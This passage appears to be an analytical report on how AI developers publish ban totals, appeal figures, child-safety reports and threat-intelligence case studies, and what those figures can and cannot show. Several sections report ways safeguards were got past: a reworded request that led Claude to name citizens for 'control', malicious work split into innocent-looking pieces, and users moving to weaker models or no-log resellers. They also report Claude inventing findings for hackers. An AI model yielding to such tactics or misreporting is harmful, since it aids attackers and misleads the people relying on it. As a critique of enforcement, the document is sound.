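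Or the company may simply have started describing its practice more fully. Its commercial terms of March 2024 already restricted customers to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024), so it could have been banning people on that ground all along and including them in the earlier totals. Anthropic hasn't restated those totals, so it's unclear whether the figures before and after the change are comparable. But the new wording can't by itself explain the jump in 2026, because it was already in place when the count was 1.45 million.

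Tighter enforcement of an old restriction could explain more of it. *Claude почав масово блокувати акаунти росіян*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ in May 2026, relayed Russian reports that several hundred people in Russia had lost their accounts. They included programmers and business owners who had got around the restrictions for years with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party payment services. Anthropic didn't comment. One expert guessed that the company was cracking down on these workarounds. Another thought that an automated system had flagged constantly changing internet addresses as suspicious, which would make the bans a side effect of fraud detection. A few hundred complaints aren't enough to establish how many accounts were banned, and the people affected evidently couldn't tell which explanation was right.

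The next total, for the second half of 2026, may be even harder to interpret. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and that another wave of bans hit Russian accounts in October. Bans could therefore rise again without any increase in abuse.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed something closer to a rate in amended papers for its planned stock market listing. Customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives the revenue as $33.242 billion, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*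 (2026) adds that they probably include other AI developers training models on Claude's answers, while Sostav mentions unauthorized resellers and users in unsupported countries.

The denominator here is public, but it is revenue. Free accounts add nothing to it, even when their owners break the rules, and a few big resellers could account for most of the violators' share. The disclosure also shows a delay between identifying a violation and ending it. According to Sostav, Anthropic said it needs time to find and block violators and receives their payments until it does. A company in that position loses revenue when it enforces its rules, and the number of bans doesn't show how long it waited to act.

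### What official statistics measure

Sociologists had the same difficulty with crime figures. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel argued that a rate of deviant behavior is a product of the organizations that define, classify and record it. Why people commit crimes is a different question from why the police record a certain number of them. If a city doubles its drug squad, drug arrests will probably rise even if nobody takes more drugs.

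Kitsuse and Cicourel thought official figures were good evidence about the agencies that produced them. In the formula above, N and v describe Claude's users, while c and M describe Anthropic. v also depends partly on Anthropic, because the company decides what counts as breaking a rule. So readers can learn little about abuse from the total, but more about Anthropic.

The 11.4 million bans in 181 days average about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 650 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Very likely, then, either software made most of these decisions or people made them in large batches without reading individual conversations. There were about 2,200 appeals a day, so fewer than fifty reviewers could give each one ten minutes. For most people, the appeal is probably the first time a reviewer could look closely at the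 case, if one does.

### Child-safety reports

Developers also count the reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The number Anthropic sends has risen even more steeply than the number of accounts it bans.

| Period | Number | Unit | Stated detection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
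| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

The number grew almost 36-fold in a year and a half. Over the same period, Anthropic began using classifiers to look for new images in addition to known ones, and it switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. The new classifiers may well have produced most of the increase.

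Newer detection methods don't explain most of the increase in Anthropic's reports, at least in 2026. Anthropic's breakdown lists 12,614 reports from hash matches, 2,018 from the classifier for new material, and 193 others, such as reports about grooming or trafficking. Hash matches alone are about twenty times the total for early 2025, when hash matching was the only stated method. Most of the increase must therefore have other causes, perhaps more uploads, larger databases of known images, or checks on more of Anthropic's services. The breakdown doesn't show which of these is responsible, but it does rule out one obvious explanation, and readers can't do the same for the 11.4 million bans.

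The three categories sum to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total. Anthropic may have left out a fourth category, or revised one number without updating the others. Overlap between categories can't explain the gap, since it would make the sum too large. The gap is under 2% and probably harmless, but outsiders can't determine its cause.

OpenAI's figures are much larger. It sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. In its report for the earlier period, OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that it files supplementary reports when it has more information about an especially serious case. If the same image turns up in fifty accounts, it can count fifty times. The numbers of offenders, distinct images and children could therefore all be considerably smaller than the number of reports.

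OpenAI also counts pieces of content, and these totals are nearly identical to its report totals. It counted 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025 and 126,226 a year later. If the two totals are as close at Anthropic, its change of unit made little difference, but they may not be, since a single report can contain many images.

OpenAI filed eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but ChatGPT doesn't necessarily have eight times as much of this material as Claude. OpenAI may have more users who upload images, or it may search more of what they upload. A developer that didn't search would report nothing, so a low number is reassuring only if we have some idea of how thoroughly the company searched.

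Even this rough comparison is impossible for bans. OpenAI's page for such figures, *Trust & transparency*, gives totals for child-safety reports and government data requests but not for banned accounts or appeals. Anthropic publishes its number of banned accounts, which is part of why its bans draw more criticism.

### How many bans were mistakes

Anyone who judges requests from the conversation alone will get some wrong, because the same request can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the activity its investigators look at falls into this gray zone, including requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website.

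Overturned bans are the only published evidence of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. They rose from 3.3% of appeals in late 2025 to 10.6% in early 2026. These figures don't show how many of the people who appealed were innocent, so they don't support ASI 启示录's conclusion that appeals are practically for show because nine in ten fail. The 42,000 overturns are 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but that isn't an error rate, because it counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly banned.

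Two simple assumptions give a sense of the range. The first is that Anthropic wrongly banned only the people who won their appeals, which makes 42,000 mistaken bans. The second is that it made mistakes at the same rate among all banned accounts as among those that appealed:

*42,000 ÷ 398,000 × 11.4 million ≈ 1.2 million*

Here are the results for all four periods:

| Period | Only successful appellants | Everyone at the appellants' rate |
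|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,500 | 46,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,700 | 47,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 42,000 | 1.2 million |

The higher estimate for 2026 is about 29 times the lower one, because there were about 29 bans for every appeal. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 11 million accounts whose owners never appealed. If Anthropic was wrong about 1% of those, it made about 110,000 more mistakes.

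On either assumption, mistaken bans grew about 25-fold in the last period while bans grew eightfold. Anthropic's bans may well have become less accurate, but reviewers may also have become more careful or more forgiving, or the mix of bans may have changed. A user accused of opening her account in an unsupported country can often disprove it by showing where she lives, but it's much harder to prove that a question about malware was innocent. If Anthropic banned more people over their location, successful appeals would become more common even if it judged harmful requests as accurately as before.

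The true number could also fall outside the range, below 42,000, because an overturn doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake. A reviewer might give someone a second chance, or restore an account once its owner has fixed a problem. Some of the overturned bans may also date from 2025, since people can appeal in January against a ban from December.

It could also exceed 1.2 million for other reasons. Reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal, and each wrong rejection makes the appellants' error rate look lower than it is. The 398,000 appeals also include those still undecided at the end of June. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are currently taking longer than normal, so there may be many of these if the same was true in June. Some people also appeal more than once. ASI 启示录 mentions a user who lost three appeals. If that is common, the share of appellants who eventually get their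 accounts back is higher than 10.6%.

The biggest unknown is whether people who appeal resemble people who don't. The owner of a thousand spam accounts may not bother to appeal any of the bans, which would make mistakes rarer among uncontested bans. Suppose that 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to scripts and that Anthropic was right about all of them. Applying the appellants' rate to the other 1.4 million gives about 148,000 mistakes instead of 1.2 million. But a wrongly banned student with a free account might simply switch to another chatbot, while a reseller whose income depends on Claude has a strong incentive to appeal and to lie. Mistakes would then be more common among people who didn't appeal. Reviewing a random sample of banned accounts would do more to settle this than further calculations from appeals.

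All of these estimates also rely on Anthropic's own reviewers to determine which bans were mistakes. A reviewer who applies the same unpublished criteria as the software will uphold a ban that fits them, even if the published policy allowed what the user did. The analyst could lose her appeal this way, and her ban would then appear correct in the figures.

### What a banned user finds out

Anthropic's help page gives only general grounds for bans. A banned user has to log in to reach the appeal form, and she can usually export her data from the same screen, although the company may restrict the export depending on what it thinks she did. If she was warned first, she had a chance to stop or object before she lost anything.

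In practice, a banned user may get little explanation. ASI 启示录 describes a developer who posted his case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He wrote that Anthropic disabled his paid account on 3 October without warning, then rejected his appeal, saying he had violated the usage policy but not citing a clause. When he wrote again, the company replied that its decision was final. This is only his side of the story, and Anthropic may have had good reasons that it didn't share.

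A better-documented dispute involves OpenAI. In October 2026, a security researcher who goes by log4j took apart a Samsung television's software and posted findings online, including evidence that the television was collecting data for targeted advertising. OpenAI then banned the researcher for cyber abuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*. log4j replied that they had used OpenAI's tools only to reverse engineer software on their own machine, never to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and blamed the ban on a primitive classifier.

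The Vietnamese site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) describes the notice in more detail. OpenAI's email arrived on 23 October, about two days after the posts about the television. It included the label "Cyber Abuse" and an appeal button, but didn't mention any particular activity. log4j estimated the loss at about $500 and wanted to know what had happened. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which activity led to the ban, and the ban may have had nothing to do with the television.

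IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported that an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, later commented on the wider complaints. He wrote that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse engineering a device, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that the company was fixing the problem. His comments make it more plausible that log4j's ban was a mistake, but they were about OpenAI's coding tool in general, and log4j may have left something out. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban was right, even with this unusual amount of press coverage.

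Other people report getting the same label for very different work. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is by a cybersecurity recruiter. He says he was pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve attacking systems with permission, and he suspects the résumés set off a classifier. OpenAI rejected his appeal with what he recognized as a form letter and told him it would consider no further requests. CafeF found one user who said a form letter had rejected his appeal in under an hour, and another who said OpenAI had restored his account after he appealed several times. None of these reports has been independently confirmed.

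If they are accurate, they also affect how to read the appeal figures. A person told only that she committed "cyber abuse" has to guess which conduct to defend. The recruiter guessed that it was the résumés, and if he was wrong, his appeal addressed the wrong conduct. Vague notices probably lower the share of appeals that succeed, and they may discourage some people from appealing at all. A low overturn rate would then partly reflect how little the company tells people.

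The security argument for hiding detection signals also applies to notices, but a notice can be useful without revealing those signals. OpenAI could name the clause and describe the activity in ordinary words, such as "requests in mid-October for help bypassing the login on a device". An attacker would mainly learn which of his projects had attracted attention, while an honest researcher would learn what to explain, such as that she owned the device.

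OpenAI already promises more than a label to users it temporarily suspends for asking ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. They get an email with the reason, the length of the suspension and a link to appeal, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI also hides the flagged conversation from their history, so users who think they were flagged by mistake can't check what they wrote. Still, it's hard to see why OpenAI should tell suspected hackers less than it tells people it suspects of seeking such material.

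Better totals wouldn't fill this gap, because a reason for a ban has to connect a rule to what a particular person did, and totals don't include that information. If an independent audit found that 99% of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 were correct, the public would learn something valuable about the company. But the remaining 1% would be 114,000 accounts, and the analyst still couldn't find out whether hers was one of them.

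## Case studies of disrupted misuse

Threat-intelligence reports describe what particular users did, which the totals leave out. They cover a few dozen operations at a time, often in great detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological research, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another model's answers). Its subjects include a radio station in the Central African Republic, a team building attack drones, and a network of dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude rather than real people.

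### How a case study is made

An investigation can start with a company's own safeguards or with an outside tip. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and evade immunity. The classifier stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because it was concerned that the application mentioned a military research institute. It found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. A Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own service.

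Investigators then work out which accounts belong together and what the users did elsewhere. One user's roughly 70 news sites looked independent but shared infrastructure, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency. A developer can see people plan and draft a campaign, which a social media company rarely can, but it can't see what happens to the material after they post it. To follow the material from there, Anthropic relies on public sources and data from other companies.

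The next step is attribution, or deciding who was behind the accounts. Users sometimes reveal this themselves. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but told Claude which institution they worked for. In harder cases, Anthropic states how confident it is. It links a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but has only low confidence that the person recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security and not part of the agency itself.

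The developer bans the accounts and may publish the case months later. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the French agency's network "early", in the sense that the sites had not yet built a real audience. But the agency registered its web domains in mid-2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onward. If both dates are right, the network ran for several months and published at least 8,913 articles before Anthropic disrupted it.

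A case study usually describes the operators, what they wanted, what they asked the model to do and how the developer responded. Many also list web addresses and other traces that help other companies find the same people. They almost never describe the signals used to detect the operation. Anthropic often says it has built new detections around an operation's "behavioral signature" without describing the signature. It also seldom discloses when a system first flagged an account, how many violations the user had already committed, or whether the user got a warning. These details would help users work out how close they are to a ban.

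In its biological cases, Anthropic also withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and some of the agents involved. The users are working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that they meant any harm.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered several kinds of misuse, including a content farm linked to a Russian network called Rybar and a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The June, August and October reports were about influence operations. They covered two campaigns from China, a bogus research institute promoted from Russia, and the Russian think-tank in Latin America together with an Iranian operation that invented journalists.

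Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, covers misuse of both Google's own model, Gemini, and AI tools made by other companies. A case in the tracker therefore need not involve a Google account or a Google rule, which makes the tracker more useful for defending networks than for assessing Google's safeguards. Google also sells threat intelligence, and the page invites readers to request a demonstration.

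### What one case can establish

A well-documented case can show that some misuse occurred and that the developer eventually found it. It can also show how long the misuse lasted, what the model did or refused to do, and what conduct the developer treats as a violation. Few cases show all of these equally well. The two cases below come from Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's October report.

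| | Hacktivist campaign (Anthropic) | "Dark Clark" (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Break-ins at 14 or more organizations, and a site exposing people's politics | A front research group in Latin America, with fake documents and audio scripts |
| Duration | One month | No start date reported |
| Accounts | Stolen keys, number not given | Not disclosed |
| What the model did | Wrote and debugged software for the attacks | Wrote internal reports and public content |
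| Refusals reported | None | None |
| Conduct treated as a violation | Hacking and exposing private data | Hiding who is behind political material |

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives, working alone, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The hacker then combined the stolen material with older leaks and published a tool for searching by name for people connected to a political movement.

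The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that a business's software uses to reach Claude. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, which probably made them harder to notice. The abused accounts belonged to victims, and Anthropic doesn't mention banning anyone in this case, so one of the most damaging operations in the report may not have added to the count of banned accounts.

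Anthropic's figures for the dating apps cover two weeks in April 2026. In that time, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages while posing as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people took part in the conversations. The studio had more than 20 apps, so it had presumably been in business for longer than those two weeks.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, OpenAI called the Russian operation "Dark Clark", and the operators ran their Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and interfere in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. The center's unwitting local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports.

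Much of the evidence comes from internal reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. CNA reported that the operators claimed credit for things they hadn't done and asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could also claim. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the reports, which also described attempts to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia. The case is therefore good evidence that the operation existed, but weaker evidence of how much it did.

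Without a start date or a count of accounts, the details that matter most for judging OpenAI's safeguards, readers can't tell whether OpenAI stopped a handful of accounts within weeks or missed dozens for a year. The Iranian operation in the same report is easier to date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation's earliest known article appeared in July 2025 and its latest in October 2026. The operators may not have used ChatGPT for every article, but they were active for about fifteen months, up to the month OpenAI exposed them.

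### What the model refused

Refusals are the best evidence in these reports about the model's training. Neither case in the table includes one, but many others do. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

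Anthropic also reports failures. A user linked to China's security services asked for help with a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but it did less well when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. These details make the rest of the report somewhat more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have left them out. That refusal rate covers only one group's most obvious requests, though, and the rate for other users may be very different.

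Claude had little reason to refuse the dating apps' requests, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service and no single conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned possible harm, for instance when a customer brought up a serious illness, but Claude still stayed in character.

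### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given since it began publishing threat reports. Ben Nimmo, who is now the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, published the scale through the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, in 2020. It ranks influence operations by how far their material travels:

1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
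2. It appears on several platforms without reaching new audiences, or reaches new audiences on a single platform.
3. It reaches new audiences on several platforms.
4. It spreads beyond social media, for example when news outlets pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as celebrities or politicians, repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or some other concrete action, or it carries a serious risk of violence.

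Dark Clark qualified because OpenAI had evidence that it prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The Iranian articles scored a 4 because real outlets had published them. For comparison, Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed that May scored above 2.

The scale measures spread, so a high score doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. The rating also covers the whole operation, not just AI's part in it. Dark Clark's unwitting employees seem to have produced most of its original content, and they might have drawn the same comments from politicians even if the Russians had written their internal reports without AI.

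OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT played an even smaller part. The operators used it mainly to write social media posts promoting a website called the International Burke Institute. They didn't use OpenAI's models for the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. It placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3, largely because some of the campaign's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

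Ratings also depend on who applies the scale. Anthropic gave a Malaysian operation a 2 because it used several platforms but hadn't broken out to real communities. It gave an operation in Bangladesh a 3, although it found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the channels and accounts that carried them. Anthropic may have counted some of those channels as independent of the operator, but it couldn't identify all of them. A one-category difference between two companies' ratings, or even between ratings in the same report, therefore means little.

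### Working out a rule from its examples

Users can try to learn from published bans how a developer applies its policy, including some things the policy's text doesn't state. For example, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform while the project was still a pilot, before Anthropic had seen any sign that the vendor was using the more intrusive stages against real targets. Users can infer that building such a system is a violation even if nobody has yet been hacked with it.

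In the drone case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which seems to have been a group of Russian freelancers, and found that eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic explains in its chapter on weapons that "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, so it presumably banned those eight too. That would mean a user can lose an account that never sent a harmful request because of what an associate did with another one. This matters to anyone who shares an office or a client with strangers, but it appears only in the details of this case.

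Other cases are harder to learn from because the developer had more than one reason to act. Two of the biological cases concern researchers who used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through, which the company says was by design. It banned the researchers in May 2026, and the deciding reason was that they used Claude from countries where it isn't available. A toxin researcher in Boston therefore can't tell from these cases whether her own work is acceptable, even though they appear in Anthropic's chapter on biological misuse.

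In the Kenyan case, a user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 political tweets meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and ran an identical process for retail brands. The political tweets clearly broke the rules, but here too, readers can't tell whether a marketer who did only the retail work would have kept the account.

The deeper problem is that the reports contain no acquittals. A lawyer can find the line between theft and borrowing because courts publish cases on both sides of it, including convictions that a higher court overturned. Developers publish the convictions. Suppose the analyst, who wanted a harmless file to test her company's antivirus software, reads that Anthropic banned an Iranian group for disguising malware. Two very different rules would explain that ban:

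- Anthropic bans people who disguise malware to use against victims.
- Anthropic bans anyone who repeatedly asks how to get past antivirus software.

The Iranian group broke both rules, as would most attackers whose cases are notable enough to publish, but the analyst would break only the second. To find out which rule applies to her, she would need a case in which someone made similar requests and kept the account. None of these reports includes one, and more examples of obvious criminals being banned wouldn't answer her question.

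Developers have an understandable reason to leave out borderline cases they permitted, since the customers did nothing wrong and probably don't want a company writing about their conversations. But developers could change the details or invent examples, as law professors do. Anthropic came close to describing permitted cases when it disclosed that it had searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. It said most were ordinary civilian science but didn't explain why it classified them that way.

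Even a complete set of cases would also differ from legal precedent because developers don't promise to treat future users as they treated past ones, whereas courts are expected to explain why they depart from their earlier decisions.

### How publishers choose their cases

Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The report has nine influence operations and one scam, a ratio that reflects what the company found interesting rather than how common each kind of misuse is among its users. This selection also makes any trend that a developer claims to see across its cases less reliable.

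Commercial interests can also affect which cases a developer publishes. Anthropic's chapter on distillation accuses seven Chinese companies of copying Claude, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. All seven build their own AI models, so Anthropic gains if customers and governments think badly of them. This gives Anthropic a reason to publish the accusations that it doesn't have for, say, a romance scam, though the accusations may still be true.

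OpenAI's report of June 2026 raises the same concern more sharply. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and cartoons claiming that AI data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy. OpenAI depends on data centers, and many Americans oppose them for reasons unrelated to China. An obvious criticism is that this publicity makes those Americans look like dupes of a foreign government. Readers were likely to remember the claim in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans against data centers*, which leaves out how few people the campaign reached.

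OpenAI anticipated some of this. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns in a legitimate debate, which Nimmo described to CyberScoop as "genuine and pre-existing". It found no evidence that the data-center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and it rated the other campaign a 1. At an event on the company's forum, Nimmo and a colleague stressed that OpenAI investigates deception and hidden coordination, not political opinions. By this standard, someone in China who poses as an American to write an angry letter about a data center loses their ChatGPT account, even though an American could use ChatGPT to write the same letter.

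That distinction is sensible, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI applied it dishonestly, but it doesn't explain why such a small operation deserved its own report. OpenAI said the operation mattered because it showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing, not because of how many people they had persuaded. The report also describes accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, although none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the tariff campaign because they interacted with that campaign's accounts. OpenAI's usage policy could hardly apply to people who weren't known to be using its product, so in this part of the report the company is defending its reputation more than enforcing its policy. The best test of its motives would be whether it gave as much space to an equally small foreign campaign in favor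 of data centers.

### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can often confirm that the public part of an operation existed by visiting the fake news sites and reading the posts. They usually can't confirm that the same people were behind all of it or that AI did what the developer claims, because that evidence is in the developer's logs. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Nimmo said OpenAI had been able to connect a set of tweets with articles in Latin American news outlets only because it could see how the operators used AI.

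In a November 2025 report, Anthropic said that hackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Several security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders search for in their own systems. Others doubted the percentage, partly because Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had often overstated its findings to the hackers and had sometimes made them up.

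Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Those organizations could check its account against their own records, but critics and the public could not verify it.

The September 2026 report gives outsiders more evidence to check. Anthropic lists indicators for many of its cases, and some of its findings match what others had already published. Microsoft had described part of a Russian espionage group's method in July, and the journalism network Forbidden Stories had reported on the surveillance vendor's product in 2023. This evidence makes it much harder to believe that Anthropic made up the operations. It doesn't settle disputes like the one over the 80% to 90% figure, because an attacker's web address doesn't show how much of the attack a model carried out.

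### No cases found on the strongest models

Anthropic states that only one misuse case in its September report, a distillation case, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos-class models. In the hacking chapter, it says it found no malicious activity on these models and mentions safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. A reader could easily conclude that the safeguards had kept criminals away.

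As with low numbers of child-safety reports, though, how reassuring this is depends on how good the search was. Suppose five groups had been misusing these models and Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing any one group would be 80%, and the chance of missing all five would be:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33*

If Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each of five operations, it would miss all five about a third of the time. If the chance were 50%, it would miss all five only 3% of the time, and finding no cases would be quite reassuring. At 20%, there would have to be 14 operations before the chance of missing them all fell below 5%. Anthropic publishes neither its detection rate nor an estimate of how many operations it misses.

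Anthropic's chances of finding each group may not be independent either. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations, and some continued to do so after Anthropic's first round of bans. If all five groups used the same kind of service, Anthropic might find all of them or none, and the chance of finding none could be as high as 80%.

The models also hadn't been available for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and took it out of service for part of the summer, so people could use it for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Outsiders can't tell how many people used it. Mythos had been around somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* mentions an April dispute over how many security flaws it had found. But Anthropic never opened Mythos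 Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, to the general public, and the people it selected were presumably much less likely to be criminals.

Investigations also take time. The hacktivist's campaign lasted a month, and a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with older Claude models over several weeks. An operation that began on Fable in August could easily have been too recent to appear in a report published in September.

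The apparent exception is Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The bird flu researcher also ended up using Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones would have blocked the work. In both cases the safeguards seem to have worked, but the users moved to models without them.

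## Trends claimed from the cases that were caught

Developers also pool the cases they have caught and draw conclusions about how misuse is changing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, is a detailed example. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concludes that attackers who use AI are becoming more numerous and more dangerous. The data are good evidence about the banned accounts but much weaker evidence about the attackers Anthropic didn't catch.

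### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts than these during the year. The researchers chose these because their records had enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data from it. The researchers summarized what each account's user had done and matched the techniques in each summary to catalogue entries. This produced 13,873 observed actions, or about 17 per account.

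Most users wanted help preparing an attack. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, 560 of the 832 users used AI for work such as writing malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts:

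| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can help with the harm, and a product that can automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the model's help |

Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues summed them instead, to also catch cases where a factor is missing, such as a beginner who accidentally builds a working self-spreading exploit without meaning any harm. An account with no points for impact could in principle still score 70. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

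The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months.

### What the rise could mean

That result could support three different claims:

- The accounts that Anthropic caught and studied became riskier.
- Attackers who use Claude became riskier in general, including the ones Anthropic missed.
- The number of attackers who use Claude grew.

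The data support the claim about the studied accounts, as long as the score meant the same thing throughout the year. The claim about attackers in general also requires that the caught accounts resembled the uncaught ones equally closely in both halves of the year. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection "may have contributed to this increase". Anthropic also hedges in its shorter summary, calling the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat.

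The claim about numbers has the least support, although it comes first in the study's list of key findings. The proportion of risky accounts rose from 33% to 56%, but the researchers don't report how many of the 832 accounts came from each half. If 532 came from the first half and 300 from the second, the number of risky accounts would have fallen from about 176 to 168.

One hint about the numbers comes from an earlier version of the data, which Verizon, an American telecoms company, used in its yearly report on data breaches. That version covered 793 attackers, according to the blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, and spanned 11 months, which makes about 72 attackers a month. Guru and colleagues extended the data to 12 months, and the total rose by only 39. This is certainly not evidence that the monthly number grew. It isn't evidence of a decline either, because investigators may not have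 finished with the most recent cases.

### How detection alone could produce the rise

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the reported cases aren't a fair sample of all cases. To see how large it could be here, suppose that in each half of the year 1,000 people use Claude for attacks and 300 of them are risky.

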